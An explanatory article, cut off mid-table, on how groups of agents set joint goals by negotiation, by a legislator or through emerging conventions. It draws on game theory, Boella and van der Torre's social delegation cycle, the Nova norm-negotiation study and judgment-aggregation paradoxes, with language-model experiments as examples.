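# Setting Joint Goals in Multi-Agent Systems by Negotiation or by a Legislator

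## What a joint goal is and who can set one

A multi-agent system is a group of agents that act in the same environment and affect one another's results. An agent is a program or a person that chooses actions to pursue its own goals or goals that someone has assigned to it. Agents that have to act together need a joint goal, which is a state of affairs for the group to bring about. Some groups negotiate this goal among themselves, while others receive it from a designer, a leader, or a legislator agent, which is a single agent that sets goals or rules for the rest. Computer scientists have worked on the problem since the 1990s with tools from game theory, logic, law and sociology. More recently, researchers have put groups of language models (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) into similar situations to observe how they behave.

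### Desires, goals, norms and sanctions

Four housemates share a kitchen. One wants clean pans when she comes home late, another is afraid of mice, a third has a mother who visits without warning, and the fourth likes order. None of them wants to scrub. These desires belong to individuals. "The kitchen is clean every night" could be the housemates' joint goal, and they can share it without sharing a reason for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* gives the example of legislators from rival parties, who can pass a law together while each side acts on considerations that the other finds unacceptable.

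A joint goal doesn't specify what each housemate should do on a given day. For that the house needs a norm, an explicit rule about what agents ought to do, such as "whoever cooks washes up before bed". Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2006), in *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems*, call norms soft constraints because agents can break them. A locked cupboard, by contrast, is a hard constraint because nobody can disobey it. With a norm, somebody has to watch for violations and respond to them, often with a sanction, a penalty such as putting five euros in a jar. Boella and van der Torre (2006), in *Norm Negotiation in Multiagent Systems*, describe the joint goal as a norm's potential benefit to the agents and the obligations as its potential cost, because an agent that ignores an obligation risks a sanction.

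Setting a goal is different from dividing up the work towards it. Suppose a landlord demands a clean kitchen and will otherwise keep the deposit. The landlord has set the goal, and housemates who argue about who does the oven are only dividing up the work. *Negotiating the distribution of obligations with sanctions among autonomous agents* (Boella and van der Torre, 2004) models this kind of argument. A group already has an obligation, and its members bargain over who will carry out which part. They want to avoid the sanction the group faces if it fails, and in one version an agent that breaks off the talks also faces a penalty. Scarce skills also matter. If only one housemate can repair the dishwasher, she may get stuck with the job, or she may have more power over the others in the bargaining.

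In the two researchers' later model of goal setting, the agents' own desires drive the negotiation. The model assumes that all agents start from a symmetric position, which may not be true of real groups. When a system's builders describe its agents as negotiating, it is easy to lose sight of who set the goal, because agents that bargain freely over tasks may have had no say in what the tasks are for.

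### Why self-interest can miss what everyone wants

Suppose the housemates never discuss the kitchen and each does what suits them. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, has two standard ideas for describing where they end up. A Nash equilibrium is an outcome in which no agent could do better by changing its own choice alone. An outcome is Pareto optimal if there is no other outcome that all the agents prefer. (A stricter version also requires that no other outcome would help some agents without hurting any.) A group can easily settle into a Nash equilibrium that is not Pareto optimal, so the outcome is stable even though all the agents would prefer a different one.

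The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) introduces with two suspects in separate cells. If only one confesses, the confessor goes free and the other serves serious time. If both confess, both go to prison with early parole. If both stay silent, they get token sentences on a firearms charge. Each suspect is better off confessing whatever the other does, so two self-interested suspects both confess, even though both would prefer the outcome in which both stay silent. Mutual confession is the only Nash equilibrium. In the general version, the players "cooperate" (stay silent) or "defect" (confess). Each player ranks defecting alone first, then mutual cooperation, then mutual defection, and cooperating alone last.

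The public goods game extends the conflict to larger groups. Each of *N* agents receives an endowment *e* and decides how much of it, *c*, to put into a common pool. The game multiplies the pool by a factor *α*, greater than 1 but smaller than *N*, and shares the result equally, whoever paid in:

payoff = (*e* − *c*) + *α* × (sum of all contributions) / *N*

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, ran a version of this game with seven language-model agents, 20 tokens each per round and a factor of 1.6. If all seven contribute everything to the pool, each gets back 32 tokens. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. But a contributed token returns only 1.6/7, or about 0.23, to the agent that contributed it, so every agent gains by keeping its tokens. If one agent keeps all its tokens while the other six contribute all of theirs, it ends the round with about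 47 tokens and the others get about 27 each.

In this version agents could also join a group that allowed sanctions, where one token spent on punishment took three from its target. That creates a further dilemma, since punishing uses up the punisher's own tokens and each agent would rather leave it to the others. The four conventional models tested contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, while o1-mini, one of the models trained to reason at length, contributed 5.4. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and their scores are a poor guide to current ones. They do show that the equilibrium is a prediction about self-interested agents, which a given group may or may not be.

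In games with this structure, called social dilemmas, each agent gains by acting selfishly, but everyone does worse if all of them do so. Some problems of acting together are not social dilemmas. Drivers, for example, do not care much whether traffic keeps left or right, provided everyone picks the same side. Boella and van der Torre use this case to distinguish norms that need sanctions from norms that do not. Once the other drivers keep right, keeping right is in each driver's own interest, so this norm needs no sanction. A norm of cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma does need one, because otherwise each agent will defect even when it expects the other to cooperate.

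### Four origins

Boella and van der Torre collect from the literature on multi-agent systems four explanations of where norms come from, and identify a weakness in each. A joint goal can arise in the same ways.

The programmer can design the norms before the system runs. In the house example, the landlord does this by writing the kitchen rules into the lease before anyone moves in. Critics have objected that this approach suits open systems badly, since agents built by different owners come and go and the designer cannot know which ones will join. Davidsson and Johansson, whose work Boella and colleagues summarise, found that the designers and owners of the environment may keep control in a fairly closed society. The more open the society is, the more it has to rely on the people who build and own the individual agents.

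A single agent can act as legislator and create the norms. The housemates might appoint one of themselves as kitchen manager, who would then decide on the rule, the fine and how to check compliance. She could also respond to circumstances that the lease does not cover. But everything passes through one agent, which makes that agent a target for attack and fraud.

Norms can also emerge spontaneously, as conventions do. Nobody in the house proposed that the cook should be excused from washing up, yet after some months everyone treats the cook as excused. Boella and van der Torre report the criticisms that conventions take a long time to develop, if they develop at all, and are hard to change afterwards. Newer evidence bears on both criticisms. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) repeatedly paired up agents from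 a population of 24 copies of a language model and asked each to pick one of ten names. Both agents gained points if their names matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent had a record of its last five encounters but no information that it belonged to a population. With three of the four models tested, the whole population had settled on one name by round 15, and populations of 200 took about as long.

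So for language models in a pure coordination task, the criticism about slowness looks weak. The second criticism is stronger. Once a population had agreed on a name, it kept using that name indefinitely unless the experimenters added a large enough committed minority that always used a different one. The whole population then switched. The size of the minority needed depended on which name the population had agreed on.

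Two features of the experiment limit what a designer could build on it. First, the agents had no conflict of interest, since any name would do as well as any other. A process that gets agents to agree on a name may not help get them to wash pans. Second, the population came to favour one of two names even though the agents had no initial preference between them. Flint Ashery and colleagues trace this to how the agents responded to their accumulated memories of success and failure. Nobody decided which name would be favoured, and no single agent's first choice would have revealed the bias.

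The last origin is negotiation, in what Boella and van der Torre call a "democracy", as when the housemates hold a meeting. The difficulty is to devise a procedure that is both fair and efficient. A negotiation protocol has to fix who may propose, accept or reject a deal, in what order, and when the negotiation ends, and each of these choices can favour somebody. They also allow for negotiation by only a subset of the agents, so some of those who must live with the norm may have had no part in negotiating it. They propose a three-step model that leads from individual desires to a joint goal and then to a norm that the agents accept.

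### Legitimacy and coherence

Any of the four origins can produce a kitchen rule that people obey, so obedience alone does not show that an origin is a good way to set a goal. Two tests help compare cases.

A goal is legitimate if those bound by it have good reason to accept it because of who set it and how. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains that the sociologist Max Weber used the word descriptively, calling a regime legitimate when its participants believe in it. This test uses the normative sense, which requires the authority to meet some standard of justification. Many philosophers therefore distinguish an effective authority, which gets people to go along with its claim to rule, from a legitimate one, which has the right to rule.

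They disagree about where that right comes from. John Locke held that nobody can come under another's political power without their own consent, though he did not think consent was enough. On that view, a negotiated goal has an obvious advantage over an assigned one. Joseph Raz, a twentieth-century legal philosopher, defended the "service conception", on which an authority is justified if people do better, by the reasons that already apply to them, when they follow its directives than when they rely on their own judgement. A kitchen manager who knows about food hygiene could meet this condition even if nobody voted for her. An assigned goal is therefore not automatically illegitimate, but its defenders have to point to something about the person or agent who assigned it that gave them the right to do so.

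Research on artificial agents has its own version of the test. Conte, Castelfranchi and Dignum, whose 1998 work on norm acceptance Boella and van der Torre quote at length, argue that an agent evaluates the source of a rule before it treats the rule as a norm. The issuer must be entitled to issue norms, and the agent must not believe that the rule serves only the issuer's private interest. If the kitchen manager orders everyone to wash her pans, the others may comply, but on this account they will not recognise the order as a norm. Boella and van der Torre add that a sanction can secure compliance with a norm that nobody accepts, although a really effective norm needs acceptance as well as fear. High compliance is therefore weak evidence of legitimacy, particularly where the fines are heavy. Where the agents are programs, it may also be unclear what it would mean for a program to have a good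 reason of its own. The question is then mostly whether its principal, the person or organisation it acts for, has a good reason.

Joint goals are coherent if they can be achieved together, stay consistent over time, and translate into duties that would achieve them. "Clean every night" and "no chores on weekdays" cannot both be achieved. A house that votes for a strictly vegetarian kitchen in March and a weekly barbecue in April is inconsistent over time. If a rota covers the pans but omits the floor, everyone could do their duties and the kitchen would still be dirty. Boella and van der Torre include two of these requirements in their formal model. The joint goal must be free of contradiction whenever the background constraints are, and it must follow if every agent fulfils all of its obligations. They also require that it be possible for all agents to comply at once. Philosophers of action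 have a similar condition for shared intention. In Michael Bratman's example, two people both intend that they paint the house together, but one plans to paint it green all over and the other purple. Bratman denies that they share an intention until each also intends that their plans fit together.

A fair procedure can still give a group contradictory judgements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three colleagues at an airport who agree to take the train only if it is safe enough, quick enough and scenic enough. Each condition has two-to-one support, but each colleague doubts a different one, so all three conclude that they should not board. Voting on the conditions therefore commits the group to taking the train, while voting on the conclusion commits it to staying off. The results conflict even though every vote is honest and counts equally. One colleague deciding for all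 three could easily avoid the contradiction, but the other two might well question her authority to decide.

### Reading joint goals off behaviour

Dastani and van der Torre argue in *What is a Joint Goal?* (2002) that any feasible group decision can be described as the pursuit of joint goals, whether the agents reached it by cooperating or fell into it as an equilibrium. This includes the decision of the prisoners who both confess, even though they look like a clear case of a group without a joint goal.

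In this model, each agent has belief rules and desire rules, both of the form "if *x*, then *y*". Belief rules give the expected consequences of a decision. Desire rules specify what the agent wants in a given situation, and each agent ranks its own by importance. A group decision consists of one decision for each agent, and it is feasible if its expected consequences contain no contradiction. A desire is unreached if *x* comes about and *y* does not. To compare two decisions, an agent finds the most important desire that only one of them leaves unreached and prefers the other decision. These preferences are enough to define Nash equilibria and Pareto optimal decisions in the usual way, without numerical utilities.

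Any feasible decision determines the joint goals through the desire rules of all the agents, which have the form "if *x*, then *y*". If *x* and *y* both follow from the decision, *y* is a positive goal, which the group acts as if it were trying to achieve. If *x* does not follow, *x* is a negative goal, which the group acts as if it were trying to avoid. For example, if a housemate wants the neighbours warned whenever there is a party, and the house holds no party, then "there is a party" is a negative goal of the house.

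Dastani and van der Torre include a prisoner's dilemma in this notation but do not work out its goals. Each agent has three desires: to defect while the other cooperates, to have the other cooperate, and to avoid being exploited (cooperating while the other defects). The four possible outcomes satisfy these desires as follows.

| Outcome | Desires agent 1 fulfils | Desires agent 2 fulfils |
|---|---|---|
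| Only agent 1 defects | All three | None |
| Both cooperate | The other cooperates; not exploited | The other cooperates; not exploited |
| Both defect | Not exploited | Not exploited |
| Only agent 2 defects | None | All three |

The outcomes in the table have the same ranking as in the original dilemma. If both agents cooperate, either can fulfil its remaining desire by switching to defection. If both defect, an agent that switches to cooperation loses the only desire it had fulfilled. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium.

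All the desires are unconditional, so there are no negative goals. Mutual defection still yields two positive joint goals, though rather poor ones: that agent 1 is not exploited and that agent 2 is not exploited. Mutual cooperation yields the same two and adds that agent 1 cooperates and that agent 2 cooperates.

Dastani and van der Torre wanted this result for a practical reason. A few rules can generate an enormous number of possible decisions, and comparing them all takes a lot of computation. If every decision corresponds to a set of goals, a planner could first work out the goals, discard the infeasible ones, and only then look for decisions that achieve the rest. They concede that computing the goals is still hard in general and would need shortcuts or a simpler logic. They also write that their method is more interesting than their formal results, and that the theory rests on several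 ad hoc choices.

The first half of the theorem, that every feasible decision achieves some set of joint goals, follows directly from the definitions, as stated in the proof, because a decision's goals are the desires it fulfils. The second half is meant to lead from the goals back to the decisions they came from, but it fails in the prisoner's dilemma. The equilibrium there is mutual defection, whose only goals are that neither agent is exploited. Mutual cooperation also achieves those goals, but it is not an equilibrium. The goals therefore cannot explain why the two agents defected, and an observer who knew only the goals would have expected them to do at least as well by cooperating. The second half does hold for Pareto optimal decisions, because any decision that achieves the same goals, positive and negative, leaves no further desire unreached.

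A more basic limit is that a goal an observer infers from behaviour may never have been set by anyone. The philosopher John Searle imagined people scattered around a park who all run to a central shelter when it starts to rain. He then imagined dancers making the same movements as part of a performance. An observer who recorded only the movements would credit both groups with the goal of gathering at the shelter, but only the dancers are acting together. Searle attributed the difference to the participants' intentions. Some philosophers doubt that the difference has to lie in the participants' minds, but the example still shows that a group can behave as if it had a joint goal without having adopted one.

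Conversely, somebody can set a goal that the people serving it do not hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a graduate student whose physics research exists because the United States wants to win the space race. The student does not care about the space race and is thinking about a career and a mortgage. The government set the goal and the student's work advances it, but it would be odd to call it the student's own.

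Dastani and van der Torre's description fits all of these groups equally well. To tell them apart, one has to ask who settled the goal, which is a puzzle when the goal belongs to a group. The philosopher David Velleman pointed out that people can only intend what they take to be theirs to decide. If one housemate intends that the four of them keep the kitchen clean, she seems to be deciding for the other three, but if she leaves their part to them, it is unclear how she can intend the whole goal. Velleman's solution was that each person intends it on condition that the others do too. Critics replied that four people who are each waiting on the others may not have decided anything. A negotiation protocol deals with this by fixing when separate acceptances become a binding agreement. The puzzle does not arise with a legislator agent, because one agent sets the goal and the others are informed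 of it.

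## Negotiating goals and rules: the social delegation cycle

A group that sets its own goal has to turn its members' private wishes into duties they will carry out. In 2004 Boella and van der Torre published a model of this whole process, which they named the social delegation cycle. In that first version, a formal procedure generated the joint goal from the agents' desires. In the expanded version, *Norm Negotiation in Multiagent Systems*, the agents bargain over the goal as well.

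The cycle has three steps:

1. The agents, or representatives acting for them, negotiate a joint goal.
2. They negotiate a norm that would achieve the goal, together with its sanctions or rewards.
3. Each agent accepts or rejects the norm.

In the last step, each agent returns to the desires that started the negotiation and accepts the norm only if it serves them. In the shared house, each of the four would ask whether the washing-up rule and its five-euro fine get her what she wanted, and whether the other three will stick to the rule.

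Separating the goal from the norm makes it easier to see what people disagree about. A housemate can want a clean kitchen and still refuse a rota that makes her wash all the pans. The two researchers add that a group need not take the steps in order. It could go back and change the goal if it finds no norm that everyone accepts, but they do not specify when it should.

### Taking turns

The agents negotiate the goal and the norm under the same protocol. They take turns in a fixed order. On its turn, an agent can propose a deal or break off the talks, in which case they fail. The other agents accept or reject a proposal one after another. If they all accept, the talks succeed. If one rejects it, the proposal is defeated and the turn passes to the next agent. No agent may make the same proposal twice, so the talks must end if the number of possible deals is finite.

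Every negotiator therefore has a veto. The veto protects each negotiator from deals it dislikes, but it also favours anyone who is comfortable with things as they are, such as a housemate who doesn't mind dirt and so loses nothing by rejecting every proposal.

The model also restricts what the agents may propose. A proposed goal has to be a possible result of a merging operator, a formal procedure that turns the agents' conflicting desires into one consistent set. For norms, the model uses rules about violations. If *V*(*n*, *a*) means that agent *a* has violated norm *n*, the rules look like this:

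- Obligation to do *x*: if not *x*, then *V*(*n*, *a*)
- Sanction *s*: if *V*(*n*, *a*), then *s*
- Reward *r*: if not *V*(*n*, *a*), then *r*

An agent may propose a norm only if it is new to the group and coherent with the existing norms, meaning that everyone can comply with all of them at once and that doing so achieves the joint goal. Each sanction must be something the agent wants to avoid, and each reward something it wants. These conditions don't limit how severe a sanction can be, so they would allow a norm that expelled a housemate for leaving one pan dirty.

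The paper's inference rules also lack a step needed to check that compliance achieves the goal. Under the obligation rule, an undone task leads to a violation, but the check requires inferring from the absence of violations that everyone has done their task. Anyone who programmed the model would have to add that step.

### Three kinds of agent and five tasks

Boella and van der Torre illustrate the model with three kinds of agent that differ in what they can do. Each agent wants the tasks it cannot do itself to be done.

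| Kind of agent | Tasks it can do | Tasks it wants done |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 4 | 1, 5 |
| 3 | 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2 |

The group gets a good result if it does tasks 1, 3 and 5, and the best result if it does all five. The agents choose to do all five as their joint goal. Each agent also prefers to do no work, but it cares less about this than about getting the other tasks done.

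One negotiator for each kind then bargains over the duties. Only agent 1 can do task 1, and only agent 3 can do task 5. Two agents can do task 2, two can do task 4, and all three can do task 3, so there are twelve ways to divide the work. The example covers two of them.

| Proposal | Agent 1 does | Agent 2 does | Agent 3 does | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By agent 1 | 1 | 2 | 3, 4, 5 | Agent 2 accepts, agent 3 rejects |
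| By agent 2 | 1 | 2, 3 | 4, 5 | Agents 3 and 1 accept |

Agent 1 first proposes that agent 3 do every task it can. Agent 2 accepts this proposal, which leaves it with only one task, but agent 3 does not. Agent 2 then proposes to take over task 3 itself, and the agents reach a deal. The sanctions are the same in both proposals. Agent 1 could also have done task 3, and the paper does not explain why agent 2 didn't try to pass the task to it. The example shows which moves the protocol allows, but the paper does not derive those moves from the agents' preferences.

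Each negotiator represents a whole group, so individual agents can free ride. Suppose a task succeeds if most of the agents responsible for it contribute. The agents of kind 1 then face a social dilemma like the public goods game. Any one of them can skip its share of task 1 and still have the others do tasks 4 and 5, but if they all skip it, nobody does task 1. The norm therefore sanctions agents that don't do their share, which keeps an agent contributing if it would rather do the task than be sanctioned.

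### When an agent accepts a norm

In the third step, an agent accepts the norm if two conditions hold:

1. The norm fulfils a desire that was unfulfilled before.
2. Each of the other agents would choose to comply, provided that everyone else complies.

To test the second condition, the agent works out what the others would do, given their desires. In the five-task example, the norm meets the first condition for an agent of kind 1, since it gets that agent tasks 4 and 5. Without a sanction, the norm fails the second condition, because an agent that expects everyone else to work has a reason to stay at home. With a sanction, the others have a reason to work, and the norm becomes acceptable. Similarly, a housemate who intends to wash up might still vote for the five-euro fine because it lets her count on the others.

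The second condition makes compliance much like a Nash equilibrium, so it applies only when everyone else complies. It does not establish whether two housemates should keep washing up once the other two have stopped. Boella and van der Torre acknowledge that real norms always have exceptions and that they leave these out. They also assume that every violation is sanctioned automatically, so nobody has to detect violations or collect fines. In the public goods game with language models, by contrast, agents had to pay to punish others.

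The text explains the first condition as an agent accepting a norm when the benefits outweigh the costs, but the formal definition requires only that one more desire be fulfilled, which need not be the agent's own. Read literally, this means a housemate would accept a norm that makes her scrub the whole kitchen every night, as long as it fulfills someone's desire for clean pans. A later version tightens the condition by requiring the new situation to be better than the old one for all agents. One suggested way to check this is to compare every equilibrium under the norm with every equilibrium without it.

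### Reasoning back from the last move

An agent that thinks ahead judges a proposal both by its contents and by what it could get by rejecting it. Game theorists analyze such choices with backward induction. They start at the last possible move, work out what the agent there would choose, and then go back one move at a time, taking the later choices as known. Boella and van der Torre apply this method to the whole sequence of negotiating a goal, negotiating a norm and deciding whether to comply. Their illustration is hard to follow, partly because it mistakenly has agent 3 reject its own proposal, but the five tasks provide a simple case.

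Suppose that agents 1, 2 and 3 each have one turn, in that order, to propose a division of the work, and that the talks fail if no proposal is accepted. Each agent prefers any of the twelve divisions to no deal, and prefers fewer tasks to more. If the talks reach agent 3, it can propose to do only task 5, the only task that no other agent can do. The others will accept, because the alternative is no deal. Agent 3 knows this from the start, so it will reject any earlier proposal that gives it more than task 5. In the paper's example, agent 3 accepts tasks 4 and 5, which it would not do under these assumptions.

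If agent 2 has the last turn instead, it does even better. The other two can cover everything that agent 2 is able to do, so it can propose to do no work at all. The speaking order can therefore decide who does the work. The model takes this order as given, although in a real group somebody has to set it. (A group could draw lots, for example, or rotate the order from one negotiation to the next.)

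Backward induction starts from the last move, so it needs a limit on the length of the talks. It also needs agents that know one another's preferences. Agent 3 can make its harsh final offer only because it is sure that the others prefer any deal to none. If agent 1 would rather give up the best result than do three tasks, the offer may fail and all of them lose. An unsure agent would have to consider what agent 1 wants, what agent 2 believes agent 1 wants, what agent 1 believes about that belief, and so on. The two researchers describe how to represent such nested beliefs efficiently as an open problem. Game theorists usually avoid it by assuming that all players know the game, know that the others know it, and so on.

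### Rare abilities

According to Boella and van der Torre, power matters less in the social delegation cycle than in other kinds of bargaining because the agents are in symmetric positions when they set goals. Differences in ability matter only when the agents divide the duties. In contract negotiation, by contrast, agents also choose their partners, which gives a lot of power to those with rare skills.

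Boella and van der Torre had already shown that when a group shares out an existing obligation, having a rare ability is both a disadvantage and an advantage. Agent 1 cannot pass task 1 on to anybody, but the group cannot reach the best result without agent 1. Agent 2 is replaceable, which can work in its favour. If it walked out, agents 1 and 3 could still make a contract to do the work between them, and agent 2 would get tasks 1 and 5 done without doing anything in return. In *Fair Distribution of Collective Obligations* (2006), Boella and van der Torre add that an agent with many abilities can choose from a wider variety of proposals, which is an advantage under some protocols.

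The claim that all agents are equal at the goal stage is hard to reconcile with backward induction. Agents that look ahead will already know who is likely to get which duties while they discuss the goal. If agent 3 expects to be left with tasks 3, 4 and 5, it can veto the best result and hold out for the goal that needs only tasks 1, 3 and 5. Whether the others give in depends on how badly they need agent 3, so differences in ability can also affect the choice of goal, even when all agents have equal rights to propose and reject.

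### Representatives and the people they bind

Any large group will need a few negotiators to act for everyone. All the agents still decide for themselves in the third step, however, and they may reject what their representative agreed to. In the five-task example, agent 2 took on task 3 on behalf of every agent of its kind, and some of them may mind that task more than agent 2 does.

If those agents dislike the task more than the sanction, they will not comply. The other groups then have a reason to reject the norm too, because it fails the second acceptance condition. A representative who misjudges her own side can therefore make the agreement fail for every group. But the model has no procedure for choosing or replacing representatives, and it does not specify how many agents must accept a norm before it is binding. The authors follow Conte and colleagues in requiring only acceptance "in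 general".

The number of agents that must accept a norm is left unspecified, and it affects the norm's legitimacy. If a norm binds only after every agent has accepted it, all of them have consented, but any one of them can block it. If a majority is enough, the sanction also applies to agents that rejected the norm and whose representative may have ignored them. Consent cannot make the norm legitimate for those agents.

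### Players who set their own goal

Boella, Caire and van der Torre (2008), in *Norm negotiation in online multi-player games*, adapted the cycle for groups of people and artificial agents in virtual worlds. Their main example is the Sleeper, a monster in Sony's online game EverQuest that Sony had intended to be unkillable. Close to 200 players joined forces and had almost killed it when Sony intervened to save it. Sony let them win the next day, in a fight that took about three hours and involved 170 to 180 players from three guilds that had set their differences aside. The players had adopted a joint goal that the designer had not foreseen, though the designer could still stop them.

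The original cycle starts from the agents' desires, but players cannot see one another's desires. To let software help such a group organise itself, Boella and colleagues add a first step in which the players announce what they want and what they can do. A player types in a goal, and others press a button marked "Me too!". A player can also propose a goal on behalf of everyone, and those who disagree press "Not me!". Anyone who does not respond counts as agreeing. Each goal has one of five priorities, from "essential" down to "possible". A player who has announced a goal is publicly committed to it and cannot later claim to want the opposite.

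A proposed joint goal must then contain something that each agent wants and that no existing norm already provides, and the group must be able to achieve it. In the example, three negotiators called *a*, *b* and *c* discuss five ways of attacking a monster called the Sleeper. An existing norm already covers hitting its feet. Two joint goals give everyone something. The shorter one is to throw stones and scare the monster to death, and the longer one adds showing it a picture of someone called "M.". Agent *a* may propose the shorter goal. If the others reject it, *b* proposes the longer one, and everyone accepts because no other proposals remain.

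The authors point out that the rules of the negotiation do not determine which of the two goals the agents adopt. The expanded model of the cycle has the same limitation by design, because its authors wanted to describe which norms a group could create and leave the actual procedures for later. In the five-task example, they simply state that the agents settle on the best result. A group using the model would still need a way to choose, such as a vote or a rule that favours the goal with the highest announced priorities.

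Once the three negotiators have chosen the longer list, they divide it among themselves. Each then publicly accepts the norm by stating which goal it accepts the norm for.

| Part of the attack | Who is able to do it | Who has to do it | Who accepts the norm because of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw stones | *a*, *b* | *a* | *c* |
| Show the picture | *b*, *c* | *b* | *a* |
| Scare it to death | *c* | *c* | *b* |

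Each agent does something for another and gets what it wants from a third. No two of them could have made this exchange alone. The table also shows who depends on whom. In this model, an agent depends on a group for a goal if it wants the goal and cannot achieve it alone, but the group can and no smaller part of the group can. Agent *b* depends on *c* alone for scaring the monster, which gives *c* some leverage over *b*.

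Players can be held to the reasons they state publicly, but the protocol doesn't check whether their statements are true. A player who admits to a rare skill may get an extra duty, so she has a motive to hide it. She can also call all her goals essential. Treating silence as agreement saves time with hundreds of players, but it also attributes goals to people who were away from their keyboards. Boella and colleagues describe the protocol and work through the example, but they report no trial with players.

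### Negotiating from values

An agent using the social delegation cycle would still have to work out what to offer next. Aydoğan, Kafalı and colleagues (2021), in *Nova*, argue that earlier work on norm negotiation left out the agents' preferences and bidding strategies. This is only partly fair to the social delegation cycle, because it ranks each agent's desires, but Boella and van der Torre do not turn the ranking into a practical bidding strategy. *Nova* provides such a strategy for agents that care about different values.

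In its hospital example, the administration prioritises patient safety, the legal department privacy, and a government agency national security. They have to agree on norms for handling patients' records. A norm in Nova is a commitment, a prohibition or an authorisation. It specifies the party it applies to, the party on the other side, the action, and any condition under which it comes into force.

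An agent makes a counteroffer by revising the norm it has just received. It can change who the norm applies to, change the action or the condition, or replace an authorisation with a prohibition. Each agent gives its values weights that add up to 1. To score a revision, it adds the weight of every value that the revision serves better and subtracts the weight of every value that it serves worse:

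score = (weights of the values that gain) − (weights of the values that lose)

Suppose the hospital gives privacy a weight of 0.7 and national security 0.3. A revision that narrows access from the whole agency to a single officer improves privacy but weakens security, so it scores 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The agent keeps only revisions with a positive score and links them into a graph of possible offers. It starts with the offers it prefers most and moves to less favourable ones as the deadline approaches. Among equally good offers, it picks the one most similar to the other side's last proposal. It accepts a proposal that is at least as good as the offer it was about to make.

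In one sample negotiation, the agency first asks for unrestricted access to patients' records, and the hospital responds by proposing a prohibition. The agency then proposes an authorisation limited to cases of national security, which the hospital further restricts to a single government officer. Neither side had proposed the resulting norm at the start.

Aydoğan and colleagues tested the strategy on 16 computer science students, who played the government agency while software played the hospital. Seven students had a hard target, unrestricted access. The other nine had an easier one and could settle for access by one officer in cases of national security. Every student negotiated against both Nova's agent and a simpler program that conceded one step at a time, regardless of how much time was left. Each session lasted up to five minutes.

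| Average result | Hard target: Nova | Hard target: simpler program | Easier target: Nova | Easier target: simpler program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint score of both sides (0–1) | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Rounds | 8.7 | 11.0 | 8.6 | 9.8 |
| Student's rating of the agreement (0–10) | 6.4 | 3.7 | 7.8 | 4.6 |
| How collaborative the opponent seemed (1–7) | 4.5 | 3.2 | 4.8 | 3.3 |

The averages favour Nova throughout, but the evidence is weak. Differences in joint score and number of rounds were not statistically significant for either target. The students' ratings of the agreement and of their opponent's collaboration differed significantly only with the easier target. Three students in each group reached no agreement with the simpler program, which lowered its joint scores. According to the printed instructions, everyone also faced Nova's agent first, so tiredness or practice may account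 for part of the difference.

Nova also leaves out the first step of the social delegation cycle, in which the parties adopt a joint goal. The parties go straight to bargaining over a norm, each with its own values. This suits a hospital and a government agency that may never agree on what the records are for, but it means they can't check a norm against a goal they have both accepted. In the experiment, the researchers also told the students what to value and which outcomes to accept. No one negotiated for the patients, so their privacy counted only as much as the hospital's software weighted it.

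## Merging conflicting goals into a consistent set

Agents in the social delegation cycle may only propose a joint goal that a merging operator could have produced from their desires. Voting on each possible goal separately would be simpler, but it can produce a contradictory set of goals even when each agent's own wishes are consistent.

### Voting goal by goal

Three agents share a house and are thinking about getting pets. Let *p* be "we get a dog" and *q* be "we get a cat". Agent 1 wants both animals, agent 2 wants only a dog, and agent 3 wants only a cat.

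| | *p* | *q* | *p* and *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Agent 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The household has decided to get a dog, to get a cat, and not to get both. This inconsistency is an example of the discursive dilemma, which also arose when the airport colleagues voted on whether to take the train. It can also develop over months. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) gives the hypothetical example of a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. When the party has to decide in September whether to cut other spending, its earlier votes limit what it can consistently decide.

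Changing the size of the required majority doesn't solve the problem. List and Pettit consider procedures that accept any combination of consistent opinions, treat all agents alike, and treat all propositions alike, so that the decision on each proposition depends only on who supports it. They prove that no such procedure can guarantee a set of decisions that answers every question, contains no contradiction, and includes everything that follows from it.

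The table above is enough to prove this for three agents. "Dog", "cat" and "not both" each have two supporters, so a procedure that treats agents and propositions alike must accept all three or reject all three. Both outcomes are inconsistent, because accepting all three means having a dog and a cat but not both, and rejecting all three means having no dog, no cat, and both. Adding pairs of agents who disagree about every proposition extends the argument to any larger odd number, and an even-numbered group can tie.

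Numerical targets have the same problem. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) gives an example in which three experts estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its total output. The median estimates are €106,000, 26 million and €2,900 billion, but the first two figures multiply to €2,756 billion. The averages are inconsistent too. These are estimates, but agents that voted on three linked targets would face the same inconsistency.

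A group can avoid the dilemma if it gives something up. It could vote only on *p* and *q* and derive the rest logically. The house would then get both pets, although two of the three housemates don't want both. People may also disagree about which goals to vote on first. The group could instead require a larger majority, but with three propositions it has to be more than two thirds. For three housemates that means unanimity, and they would decide nothing. Discussion might bring their views closer. If the agents can line up so that, for every proposition, its supporters are all at one end, then majority voting in an odd-numbered group gives a consistent result, which is the view of the agent in the middle.

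The group could also let one agent decide, either always or only when the votes conflict. List and Pettit compare this to the authority of company directors, who still have to face appeals and shareholder revolts. Groups of language models often give this role to a judge. According to *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025), most of these systems decide by majority vote, by consensus or through a judge. A judge can keep the answers consistent, but the agents then no longer have an equal say. A majority vote avoids this choice between consistency and equality as long as the group has only one yes-or-no question to settle.

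### Ranking joint goals

Groups often need an order of priority as well. Suppose the housemates rank three possible joint goals:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Clean kitchen | Quiet evenings | Low bills |
| Agent 2 | Quiet evenings | Low bills | Clean kitchen |
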